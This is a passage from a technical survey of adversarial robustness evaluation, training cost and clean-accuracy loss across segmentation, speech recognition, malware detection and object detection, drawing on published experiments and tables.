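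Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, extended the test to 22 defended models and ten attacks, including four from an earlier version of SEA. At ε = 8/255, all the models trained on batches in which half the images were altered scored close to zero on every metric. No single attack was enough to show this. On Cityscapes, one setting of DAG, an older attack, lowered a DDC-AT model's score only from 49.63% to 45.29%, while the ten attacks together lowered it to 0.02%.

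Networks trained only on altered images showed some robustness, but how much depended heavily on the metric. One such network had a pixel accuracy of 46.15% under attack on Pascal VOC. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in that validation set, and when Halmosi and colleagues excluded it, the network's accuracy under attack fell to 9.06%.

The usual class-wise mIoU pools pixels across the test set, so it can also hide failures on small objects. Suppose one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. A model that segments the large bird perfectly and misses the small one has a pooled IoU of 10,000/10,100, or 99%. Averaging the two images' IoUs instead gives 50%.

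Halmosi and colleagues found this pattern in the models of Croce and colleagues, which had the highest robust pixel accuracy in their comparison. Under attack, the smaller model's class-wise mIoU fell from 72.09% to 32.79%. Its image-wise score, which excludes the background, fell from 42.29% to 7.31%. Part of this difference comes from excluding the background, but small birds also disappeared from the predicted masks while a large one partly survived.

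DDC-AT had appeared to gain robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which would have counted against the min-max view. Halmosi and colleagues re-tested the published models partly because that result seemed implausible. DDC-AT turned out to have almost no robustness, so its results can't show whether robustness reduces clean accuracy in segmentation.

### Targeted and untargeted scores in speech

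In speech recognition, a defence can look strong or weak depending on which transcript the evaluator compares with the output. Suppose the speaker says "turn the kitchen light off", the attacker wants "open every front door now", and the model outputs "turn a chicken light of". All five words differ from the attacker's sentence, so the targeted word error rate is 100% and the defence appears to have succeeded. But three of the five words differ from what the speaker said, so the untargeted rate is 60% and the transcript is useless.

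Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*, measured both rates on 100 recordings. They took an ordinary speech recognizer and continued its training on recordings altered by seven-step PGD. Under a 500-step attack that could change each sample by up to 0.01, the error rate against the attacker's sentence was 91.07%, compared with 16.37% for the undefended recognizer. By that measure, the defence worked very well. But its error rate against the correct transcript was 68.84%, compared with 4.97% on clean recordings. (All these systems also added a little random noise to their input.)

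Even 68.84% probably understates the damage an attacker could do. The attacks in this experiment all tried to make the model output a chosen sentence, and any increase in error against the correct transcript was a by-product. An attack that aimed to increase that error might do more damage.

The targeted score also depends heavily on how many steps the attack runs. With seven PGD steps, Joshi and colleagues found error rates above 90% against the attacker's sentence for every system, defended or not, so the systems could not be told apart by this score. Das and Chau, whose defence uses several training tasks rather than adversarial training, found that the targeted error rate for their baseline fell from 93.35% to 49.79% as the attack went from 500 to 2,000 steps. A defence tested with too few steps can therefore appear to block an attack that would succeed with more.

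A larger perturbation can reverse the ranking of defended and undefended systems. When Joshi and colleagues raised the limit to 0.1, five times the largest value used in training, the attacker came closer to the chosen sentence on the adversarially trained recognizer than on the undefended one. The error rate against that sentence was 10.03% for the defended recognizer and 17.19% for the undefended one.

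The attacker's goal can also change which architecture looks more robust. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared normally trained speech recognizers built on Transformers with others built on LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step. The Transformers were harder to damage with untargeted PGD but easier to steer toward a chosen sentence. A targeted attack succeeded on every recording with the Transformers, using very faint noise. With the two LSTM models, it succeeded on 66% and 91% of recordings and needed louder noise. Olivier and Raj could not fully explain the difference.

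*There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found a similar split for Whisper, a speech recognizer trained on a large and varied collection of speech. Whisper was no more robust to untargeted attacks than similar models trained on less data. It was somewhat more robust to targeted attacks, though these still succeeded on 50% to 90% of sentences.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) points out that a sufficiently strong guarantee against untargeted attacks would also rule out targeted ones, because a model that always outputs the correct transcript can never output the attacker's. The reverse does not hold, as the kitchen light example shows. Das and Chau regard targeted attacks as the greater threat, which is reasonable for a voice assistant that can transfer money. *TransferBreaker* argues that untargeted attacks matter too, for example when a speaker wants to evade moderation or keyword search.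 Robust accuracy in image classification usually counts any wrong label as a failure, so the closer match in speech is an untargeted attack scored against the correct transcript.

### Feature vectors and real malware files

A robustness score computed on a malware detector's feature vectors can understate or overstate the detector's robustness to attacks that use real files. It understates robustness if the attack succeeds only with vectors that no working program could have. Even a modified program that still runs may fail to evade the detector. Bostani and colleagues note that some attacks add bytes to parts of a Windows file that do not execute, and a defender may discard those bytes before classification.

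A robustness score is too high if a real attacker can make changes that the test did not cover. For instance, copying a block of code from a harmless app into a malicious one may change dozens of features, so a test that allows only ten changed features would not cover this attack.

Bostani and colleagues tested Android detectors with two attacks that produce realizable adversarial examples: PK-Greedy, which requires full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which uses only the detector's predictions. One neural network trained against PK-Greedy had a robust accuracy of 63.6% against PK-Greedy and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same type of network trained against JSMA, an attack that changes only feature vectors, had 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. Training on realizable examples therefore did not guarantee robustness to other realizable examples.

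An attacker with full knowledge of the model is usually the worst case for images, but not always for malware. Bostani and colleagues found that neural networks trained against PGD were often less robust to EvadeDroid than to PK-Greedy, the attack with full knowledge. An attack's success on real programs also depends on which edits it can make, and knowing the gradient does not give the attacker more edits to choose from.

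Feature-space tests can overestimate robustness even to feature-space attacks. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, worked with features that are either 0 or 1. A gradient attack designed for images may move several of these features from 0 to 0.3, and ordinary rounding then returns them all to 0, undoing the attack. A better rounding method raised the success rate of one standard attack on an undefended detector from 49.45% to 100%.

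Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built an attack specifically for such features and tested it on PAD-SMA, a defence that had kept more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks. The new attack evaded PAD-SMA 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, and 94.56% of the time with no limit on changes. Without a limit, it also evaded two adversarially trained detectors 99.45% and 96.62% of the time. These results show that the earlier tests were weak, but they do not show how often real malware would escape, because the attacks changed feature vectors and not apps. Without a limit, an altered vector may also come to resemble that of a harmless app, which a good detector should classify as harmless.

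### Adjusting for the undefended model

Even a reliable robust accuracy does not reveal how much of the robustness came from adversarial training. Some detectors resist an attack fairly well without it, perhaps because their features are hard to change. Bostani and colleagues therefore compare each trained model with an ordinary model of the same kind under the same attack:

$$R_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v}\times 100$$

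R_h is the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained model and R_v is that of the ordinarily trained model, both in percent. The numerator is the gain from adversarial training, and the denominator is the largest possible gain.

Suppose adversarial training raises detector A's robust accuracy from 10% to 55% and detector B's from 60% to 80%. B has the higher final score, but A has the larger gain, 45 points against 20. Their relative robustness is the same, 50% (45/90 for A and 20/40 for B), because training removed half of the errors each ordinary model made under attack.

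The formula can be extended to speech, where error rates can exceed 100%, if it is read as the share of errors removed. In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the error rate against the correct transcript under the 500-step attack from 101.41% to 68.84%, removing about 32% of the errors. For segmentation, 100% is a rather high maximum, since even an undefended model may have an mIoU of only 75% on clean images.

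The formula turns small differences into extreme values when the ordinary model is already very robust. For example, if R_v is 95% and R_h is 90%, relative robustness is −100%. The formula also cannot correct for a weak attack. Halmosi and Jelasity's scores for DDC-AT give a relative robustness of about 27% under six-step PGD and 0.2% under all their attacks combined.

### Common tests for object detectors

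Recent benchmarks for object detection make evaluation more uniform, though they cover different threats. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) re-tested 11 published defences with 13 attacks on 11 detectors. The attacks use patches, which change a limited area of the image by any amount, rather than changing every pixel slightly. Attacks adapted to a particular defence could substantially bypass the existing defences. In these tests, average precision on the attacked object was a better guide to a defence's performance than its accuracy at locating patches. This supports scoring the detector's final output, but the results do not show how well adversarial training works against small-norm perturbations.

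*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) addresses that question more directly. Its detection benchmark supports FGSM, PGD and a similar multi-step attack under several norms, on three datasets and with almost all prominent detector designs. Using common code and settings removes one source of disagreement between studies. But these attacks are general-purpose, and the experience with segmentation is a reason to also test with attacks designed for detection before trusting a high score.

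Robustness scores also depend on what counts as a successful attack. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares conventional detectors with vision-language models, which take images and text and can include a bounding box in their answer. It counts a patch as successful if the person wearing it escapes detection. The IoU threshold is 0.5 for both kinds of model, and the confidence threshold is 0.5 for detectors that recognize a fixed list of classes.

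That criterion can give a very different result from mAP. Suppose an attack lowers the confidence of every detection from 0.6–0.9 to 0.2–0.4 without changing the boxes or their order. Every person escapes detection at the 0.5 threshold, but mAP stays the same as long as the evaluator keeps the low-confidence boxes, because mAP depends on the order of the detections. A drop in mAP in one study is therefore not a substitute for an escape rate in another.

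### What a fair comparison requires

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets as sources of bias in robustness tests. Their remedy, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. A comparison across tasks needs the same care, and the evidence from the four tasks suggests more specific conditions:

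- The attacks should suit the task and take the defence into account, and the evaluator should add steps and further attacks until the score stops falling noticeably.
- The attacker should have the same kind of goal in each task, preferably any wrong output.
- The perturbation set should contain changes that a real attacker could make, which for malware means working files.
- An undefended model of the same design, trained on the same data, should face the same attacks.
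- The evaluator should report clean performance and use a score that does not hide important failures, such as the loss of small objects.

Meeting all five would still not make the raw percentages comparable, because a change of 8/255 in a pixel, a change of 0.01 in an audio sample and a block of code added to an app have no common scale. Researchers can compare patterns instead, such as whether clean performance falls as the training attack gets stronger, or whether robust performance declines late in training.

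In segmentation, Halmosi and colleagues come closest to meeting the conditions: they use ten attacks, include ordinary models for comparison and report image-wise scores. Croce and colleagues also meet most of the conditions, but their class-wise scores can hide the loss of small objects. Bostani and colleagues meet most of them for Android malware, although their two attacks cannot represent every edit an attacker might make, and their results may not carry over to Windows programs. In speech, Joshi and colleagues report clean, targeted and untargeted error rates and include an undefended recognizer, but they used only targeted attacks and 100 recordings. The detection benchmark for patches meets several of the conditions, but only for patch attacks, so readers have to judge small-norm adversarial training of detectors from individual studies and look closely at the attacks each one used.

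## What adversarial training costs

For images, counting passes through the network gives a good estimate of how much the attack before each update lengthens training. An ordinary update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient for the weights. Each PGD step also takes one forward and one backward pass, but computes the gradient for the pixels. With K attack steps, an update takes K + 1 pairs of passes instead of one, so training takes about K + 1 times as long, the factor that Croce and colleagues also give. A classifier that normally trains in one day would need about eleven days with ten attack steps (PGD-10).

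This estimate assumes that an attack step takes as long as an ordinary update. If U is the number of updates, t the time for an ordinary update and s the time for one attack step on a batch, the total training time is

$$T = U\,(t + K s)$$

When s equals t, this is K + 1 times the ordinary training time, Ut. For images, s can be somewhat smaller than t because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights. In a typical network, these take roughly as long as the forward pass or the gradients for the layers, so five attack steps would multiply training time by about 4.3 instead of 6. Altering only half of each batch roughly halves s. A model may also need more updates to become robust than to become accurate, which would increase U.

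### Faster training for image classifiers

Single-step training sets K to 1, so an update takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. The usual version starts from a random point within the ε limit and takes one FGSM step. It is the simplest way to save time, but it risks catastrophic overfitting.

Free training, a method from Shafahi and colleagues, keeps several attack steps but takes two gradients from each backward pass, one to update the weights and one to move the alteration. Once a backward pass has reached the first layer of weights, it needs little extra work to reach the pixels. The method repeats this process m times on the same batch, then starts the next batch from the current alteration.

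Free training updates the model m times in a row on each batch and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total work constant. With m = 8, 80 epochs become ten. This takes about as many forward and backward passes as 80 epochs of ordinary training, while PGD-7 would take eight times as many. The drawback is that the weights change after every attack step, so the attack never takes more than one step against the same model.

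Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* that free training is 7 to 30 times faster than PGD training but still slower than ordinary training. They also describe YOPO ("you only propagate once"), which reuses part of the gradient so that most attack steps need not go through the whole network, and is four to five times faster than PGD training.

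Pan and Yao (2026) report more recent timings in *FastAT Benchmark*. They trained the same network with more than 20 methods on each dataset, using the same settings and no extra data. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, time (s) | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, time (s) | Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy (%) |
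|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 50.49 | 28,573 | 19.77 |
| Free training | 1,979 | 44.34 | 8,293 | 13.51 |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 47.77 | 8,163 | 18.79 |
| LIET | 2,605 | 49.99 | 11,463 | 19.88 |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 47.99 | 35,944 | 17.87 |

N-FGSM, LIET and GradAlign are single-step methods that protect against catastrophic overfitting in different ways. N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise, LIET removes label information during training, and GradAlign penalizes differences between gradients at neighbouring points. LIET came within half a percentage point of PGD on CIFAR-10 in 37% of PGD's training time, and slightly exceeded it on Tiny-ImageNet in 40% of the time. GradAlign also uses a single attack step, but its penalty made training 26% slower than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet.

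Some methods save time but use more memory. FGSM-PGI, which starts each search from information saved from earlier ones, used 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, while PGD used 4.56 GB. Pan and Yao do not include an ordinarily trained model, so their times show which methods are faster but can't be used to check the K + 1 estimate.

### Object detection

Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a detector that takes four successive frames from a car's camera and finds the cars and pedestrians in the last one. Training with five-step PGD took five times as long as ordinary training on both driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, whether the attack was faint noise over the whole image or a small patch covering about 1% of it. The simple estimate is a factor of six, or 4.3 if attack steps skip the weight gradients, so the slowdown for this detector is about what one would expect for a classifier.

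The researchers decided against free training and YOPO because they wanted their attack to make real objects disappear from the detector's output. Raising the detector's ordinary loss made it report objects that did not exist, so their attack lowered a loss that compares the output with an empty list of objects. The weights still had to learn from the loss for the correct boxes. Free training requires the same loss for the attack and the weights, because it computes the gradients for both in one backward pass.

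*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) also uses different losses for the attack and the weight update, but adapts free training anyway. Its attack loss limits each object's contribution and gives every class in the image equal weight, so that no single object or common class dominates the attack. The weight update uses the detector's normal loss. As in free training, the method trains on each batch several times in a row (here four) and keeps the alteration between repeats. Each repeat takes two backward passes, one for the pixels and one for the weights.

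This gives up the shared gradient but keeps the other savings in computation. In principle, the same method would also work with an attack that makes a detector miss objects, and would need about as much computation as single-step training.

Chen and colleagues compared the cost of their method with that of a ten-step version of Zhang and Wang's, which attacks the class loss and the box loss separately. By their count, the older method needs 23 backward passes per update (ten for each attack, two to choose between the results and one to update the weights), while theirs needs 2. Training would be 11.5 times faster if only backward passes took time, but the measured speed-up was 3.19 times. Other work in each update, such as loading images and matching boxes to objects, would explain the difference if it took as long as seven or eight backward passes.

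Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tested a way to avoid repeating the search. They made a set of patches against the ordinary detector, then added a randomly chosen one at about half of the training steps. This took about as long as ordinary training. For the nuScenes car and pedestrian detector, mAP under a patch attack was 0.98% without any defence, 9.13% after training with the premade patches, and 17.95% after five-step PGD training on patches. The PGD training, which attacked the current model at every step, scored about twice as high as training with premade patches but took five times as long.

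### Semantic segmentation

Adversarial training for segmentation can take more than K + 1 times the compute of ordinary training because it may also need more updates. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs, 50 epochs of training with two attack steps are enough to produce a robust classifier. When Croce and colleagues used the same number of steps and epochs for segmentation on Pascal VOC, the model had almost no robustness. They needed more epochs than in ordinary training and up to five attack steps to get satisfactory results.

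PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust models adversarial training) reduces the number of updates needed to adversarially train a segmentation network. Such a network usually contains a backbone, which has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and a decoder, which turns the backbone's output into a label for each pixel. PIR-AT starts with a robust backbone, one that has already gone through adversarial training as a classifier, and a decoder with random weights. It then adversarially trains the whole network on the segmentation data.

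The table shows results for one network, UPerNet, on Pascal VOC. A pass here means one forward pass plus one backward pass, so the number of passes per image is the number of epochs multiplied by K + 1.

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Passes per image | Pixel accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Pixel accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
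| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 88.6 | 71.5 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 88.6 | 71.7 |

With either two or five attack steps, 50 epochs from a robust backbone matched or beat 300 epochs from an ordinary one, a sixfold reduction. On ADE20K, a harder dataset with 150 classes, 32 epochs from a robust backbone gave higher robust accuracy than 128 from an ordinary one, a fourfold reduction. Adding attack steps can also be a better use of computation than adding epochs. From an ordinary backbone, training with five steps for 50 epochs took a third as many passes as training with two steps for 300 epochs, and produced a model that was much more robust to perturbations of size 8/255.

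The sixfold figure excludes the computation used to train the robust backbone. Croce and colleagues used publicly available backbones, so they didn't have to train their own. The one in the table was trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs with two steps, or roughly 1.28 million × 300 × 3 = 1.15 billion passes. Training the segmentation model from an ordinary backbone for 300 epochs, with two steps and 8,498 images, takes about 7.6 million passes, which PIR-AT reduces to 1.3 million. Each segmentation image in these experiments has about 4.5 times as many pixels as an ImageNet image, but the backbone still needed far more computation than PIR-AT saved.

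The comparison also leaves out the pre-training of an ordinary backbone, but two-step adversarial training takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training for the same number of epochs. A robust backbone therefore saves computation overall only if enough projects reuse it. Croce and colleagues used the same backbones for Pascal VOC and ADE20K. They also found that a backbone trained with less computation, using 50 epochs of two-step training, worked well in a slightly larger segmentation network.

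### Speech recognition

The same calculation applies to speech, where PGD works much as it does for images. Joshi and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD, so each update should take about eight times as long as an ordinary one. This factor is estimated from the number of steps, not measured. Longer recordings slow both the updates and the attack steps, so they raise the total time without changing the factor much.

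Because the additional training started from an ordinary recognizer, only its updates took eight times as long. If it had a fifth as many updates as the original training, for instance, the two stages together would take 1 + 8/5 = 2.6 times as long as the original training alone.

### Malware detectors trained on working files

For malware, s can be far larger than t, because an attack step may have to produce a working program. Lucas and colleagues trained detectors that read raw bytes, using three attacks that preserve the program's behavior. The Kreuk attack appends bytes to the file. In-place replacement (IPR) swaps instructions for equivalent ones. Displacement (Disp) moves blocks of instructions elsewhere, connects them with jumps and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.

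IPR and Disp first require a disassembler to recover the program's instructions from its bytes. The attack then goes through the program's functions one at a time and generates changes that preserve their behaviour. It keeps a change only if

$$\big(e(x') - e(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_e L > 0$$

where x is the file before the change, x′ the file after it, and e the learned numbers that represent the bytes inside the detector. The condition means that the change moves those numbers in a direction that should raise the loss. The gradient therefore only helps to choose among changes that the code analysis has already produced.

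An attack could run for up to 200 iterations, each a pass through all the functions. The Kreuk attack took about 5 seconds per file, while IPR had averaged 4,424 seconds in earlier work. An epoch contained 55,000 batches with four altered files each, so an epoch of IPR training at that average would take about 31 years.

To reduce training time, Lucas and colleagues stopped the IPR and Disp attacks after 1 to 10 iterations, since the earliest iterations do most to evade detection. They also fixed rare cases in which an attack ran for days and removed unnecessary computation, which reduced the average time for five iterations from 2,116 to 132 seconds for IPR and from 233 to 63 seconds for Disp. They ran more than 140 workers on 13 servers to alter files in parallel. At 132 seconds per file, the 220,000 altered files in an epoch would take one worker 336 days, or 140 workers about two and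 a half days. In practice, an epoch took between one and ten days.

Lucas, Lin and colleagues later estimated in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* that these methods need 12 to 463 days of computation per model. This is the total processor time across all workers, and it reflects the limit on iterations. Their detailed comparison gives a figure of about six days for training on the Kreuk attack alone. Testing a trained model against the attacks takes another 1 to 35 days.

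Altered malware files also take longer to make as training progresses. PGD-10 normally takes ten steps on every image, but early in malware training an attack often succeeds within a few iterations. As the detector becomes more robust, most attacks use every iteration allowed.

### GreedyBlock-training

GreedyBlock-training, the faster method that Lucas and colleagues propose in the later study, does not require the altered files to work. For each file it alters, the program carries out these steps:

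1. It estimates how much each byte influences the detector's answer and selects between one and five blocks of influential bytes, up to a set share of the file (at most 3% in the experiments).
2. It fills the blocks with random values.
3. It adjusts those bytes as the Kreuk attack does, with a gradient step on their learned numbers and a return to the nearest valid byte.
4. It repeats the third step up to ten times, stopping early if the file gets the wrong answer from the detector.

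The method requires no disassembly or code analysis, and its search resembles PGD with at most ten steps. Lucas and colleagues call it data augmentation because the altered files are not valid programs. It still follows the min-max idea, with a perturbation set that allows any change to a limited number of bytes.

GreedyBlock-training took 91% less computation on average than the earlier methods, excluding two that needed less computation but were much less robust. The most robust GreedyBlock model took 929,000 seconds, or about 11 days, to train. The most robust model from the earlier study took about 15 million seconds, or 173 days, and was less robust to the same three attacks. The actual saving is slightly larger than these figures suggest, because the times for the earlier methods include only the attacks, while the GreedyBlock times include all of training.

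Part of the saving comes from altering fewer files and is unrelated to whether the files work. GreedyBlock-training alters one file per batch, whereas the earlier methods altered half the batch. The 91% also leaves out the search for good settings, for which Lucas and colleagues trained 375 models and spent several months attacking them. To reduce that work, they developed measures that take little computation and predict a model's robustness, including the size of its gradients and its resistance to the Kreuk attack. Using these to choose which models to attack can save 50% to 80% of the computation for testing.

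### Free training on feature vectors

Detectors that use feature vectors can also avoid code analysis. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes an Android detector that took first place in a 2025 competition on robust malware detection. It passes each app through a sequence of differently trained networks, one of which makes the final decision. The input consists of 1,461,078 binary features, which record such things as the permissions an app requests and the network addresses in its code.

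Free training has been adapted to malware detection, where features are either on or off. As with images, the method uses each batch m times, divides the number of epochs by m and keeps the alteration between repeats. Because these features cannot change by a small amount, it uses the sign of the gradient to decide whether to switch a feature on or off, and applies the change only to selected features, for example those with the largest gradients. If this leaves more than k features altered, it reverses some of the changes at random. The selection can also rule out changes that would stop an app from working.

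DeepTrust's most robust network used m = 10 and k = 100. With those values, ten epochs become one pass through the data with ten updates per batch, so the number of updates stays about the same as in ordinary training. The search takes little compute because it never has to build an app, though Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues acknowledge the common problem that an altered vector may not correspond to a working app.

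### Search cost and perturbation set

The experiments on program files make it possible to separate the time spent searching from the time spent making valid alterations. In their first study, Lucas and colleagues also altered files at random, without using the detector's gradient. For Disp and Kreuk, following the gradient took at most 12% to 20% longer, so the guidance accounted for no more than a sixth of the total time. For five iterations of IPR, the guided attack was faster, taking 132 seconds compared with 478 for random changes.

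Greedy-training, the forerunner of GreedyBlock-training, does not have to produce working files. It can be compared more directly with the methods that do, because it also altered half of each batch for one epoch. It took about 200,000 seconds for 220,000 files, or just under one second per file. From the totals that Lucas and colleagues give, Disp took about 46 seconds per file and IPR about 134, roughly 50 and 150 times as long. Most of that extra time goes to rewriting a program's instructions safely. The Kreuk attack also produces working files, but by the same calculation it took only about two seconds per file, because it adds bytes without analysing the code.

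Adversarial training requires some search, because the attack has to be updated as the model's weights change, but the objective does not fix the number of steps. PGD-10 multiplies the compute by about 11, a single step about doubles it, and free training adds little to an ordinary update. The factor of K + 1 comes from a particular way of approximating the inner maximum, and image benchmarks show that methods that need less compute can be nearly as good.

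Under the small-norm view, adversarial training for malware detection should need a different, and probably larger, amount of computation. That is correct for attacks that rewrite instructions, but not for DeepTrust's feature vectors, which allow free training even though their values are not continuous. The time per altered example in malware detection ranges from almost nothing to more than two minutes. The combination view is therefore right that computation can vary as much within a task as between tasks, although the perturbation set explains most of the variation here.

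## How much clean accuracy is lost

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Measuring this loss of accuracy requires an ordinarily trained model for comparison, ideally one with the same architecture and data. Robustness researchers often publish only the robust model's clean score, so a reader who sees that a robust classifier reaches 85% cannot tell whether ordinary training would have given 87% or 95%.

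### Image classifiers

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied the missing comparison for 186 robust image classifiers listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The gap for a robust model m is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m, r) = a_m - r$$

where a_m is the clean accuracy of the robust model and r is the accuracy of a standard model. The choice of r matters a great deal. Against the best standard model on record, the mean gap on CIFAR-10 is 12.0 points, but part of that comes from newer architectures and has nothing to do with adversarial training. The table therefore uses the published accuracy of the same architecture or, where none exists, a closely related one. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

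| Dataset and limit on changes | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Mean gap, same or similar architecture (points) | Mean gap, same architecture only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
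| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the standard models get about 5% of clean images wrong and the robust ones 12.5%, so adversarial training multiplies the errors by about two and a half. A few robust models are more accurate than their matched standard models, by at most 0.4 points.

These gaps are approximate because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the models, and about half of the comparisons use a related architecture rather than the same one. The gaps probably look smaller than they are, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the first row had extra training data and the ImageNet references come from a training recipe that has since been improved.

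The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% by 2024, the year of the newest model in the collection. Better architectures account for some of that rise.

### Object detection

Early results for detectors were much worse. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) compared several training methods on SSD, a single-pass detector. Training started from a model pre-trained on clean images and used Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Standard SSD had a clean mAP of 77.5%. Zhang and Wang's method, which attacks the class loss and the box loss separately, lowered this by 29.5 points to 48.0%. The class-aware method of Chen, Kung and Chen did slightly better, at 51.3%. On COCO, a harder dataset with 80 classes, Zhang and Wang's method lowered clean mAP from 42.0% to 24.2%.

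*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) reports a smaller loss with the same method, 20.9 points instead of 29.5. An SSD trained with it on Pascal VOC at the same limit scored 55.3%, against 76.2% for their standard SSD.

Li and colleagues then varied the training of Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. Their standard version had a clean mAP of 80.4%. The table shows the effect of changing the starting point, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the backbone's learning rate (the size of its updates). The attack in the last column takes 20 PGD steps against the class loss.

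| Starting point | Optimizer | Backbone learning rate | Clean mAP (%) | Loss (points) | mAP under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | SGD | Normal | 44.6 | 35.8 | 15.7 |
| Standard classifier | AdamW | Normal | 48.4 | 32.0 | 18.3 |
| Standard detector | SGD | Normal | 58.5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Standard detector | AdamW | Normal | 54.2 | 26.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust classifier | SGD | Normal | 64.7 | 15.7 | 29.0 |
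| Robust classifier | AdamW | Normal | 54.2 | 26.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust classifier | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 15.9 | 30.0 |
| Robust classifier | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 10.7 | 32.2 |

Every row uses the same detector design, the same images and the same limit of 8/255, yet clean accuracy falls between 10.7 and 35.8 points below that of the standard detector. Such variation within a task is expected under the combination view. The row with the highest clean score also has the highest score under attack, so most of the clean accuracy lost in the worst rows brought no gain in robustness.

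Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on COCO, with a limit of 4/255, in three detectors with very different designs. When training started from a standard backbone, clean accuracy at the 0.5 IoU threshold fell by 21.0 points for Faster R-CNN, 25.3 for FCOS and 17.1 for DN-DETR. With a robust backbone, the losses were 12.9, 14.3 and 12.8 points.

Clean accuracy falls proportionally more on small objects than on large ones. For the Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone, average precision over a range of IoU thresholds fell from 24.3% to 15.0% on small objects, a relative loss of 38%, and from 52.6% to 40.7% on large ones, a relative loss of 23%. The other two detectors show the same pattern, which isn't visible in a single mAP figure.

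### The same method on two driving datasets

The dataset can matter as much as the starting point. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained their four-frame car detector on both KITTI and nuScenes, using five-step PGD with a limit of 5/255. Average precision for cars fell from 74.8% to 62.8% on KITTI, but only from 73.2% to 72.2% on nuScenes. Doubling the limit to 10/255 lowered average precision on KITTI to 53.2%.

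The amount of data could plausibly explain the difference. The KITTI training set had 3,689 four-frame sequences, while nuScenes had 52,060, half of them mirrored copies. Schmidt and colleagues argue that robust learning needs more data, which would imply a smaller loss on the larger dataset. But the nuScenes models also trained for 100 epochs and the KITTI models for only 50, so longer training could also be the reason.

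The loss on nuScenes may instead be small because the detector is not very robust. Pavlitskaya and colleagues measured robustness with universal noise, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Under this attack, the nuScenes car detector still scored 71.9%. They also attacked the version that detects cars and pedestrians, using 1,000 steps to compute noise for one particular sequence, and this noise removed every detection. One sequence is too few to estimate robust accuracy, but the result makes the one-point loss on nuScenes hard to compare with the losses measured by Li and colleagues, who computed a separate attack for each image.

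### Adversarial examples chosen for accuracy

Training on adversarial images can also raise a detector's clean score. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduces Det-AdvProp, which alters each image with single FGSM steps, as Zhang and Wang do, then trains on the clean and altered images together with equal weight.

Det-AdvProp differs from ordinary adversarial training mainly in its batch normalization layers, which rescale the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Clean and altered images produce different means and variances, and a shared estimate may suit neither. Det-AdvProp therefore keeps a separate set of these layers for each kind of image and trains the other weights on both. After training, it discards the set for altered images, so the finished detector is the same size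 and speed as a standard one.

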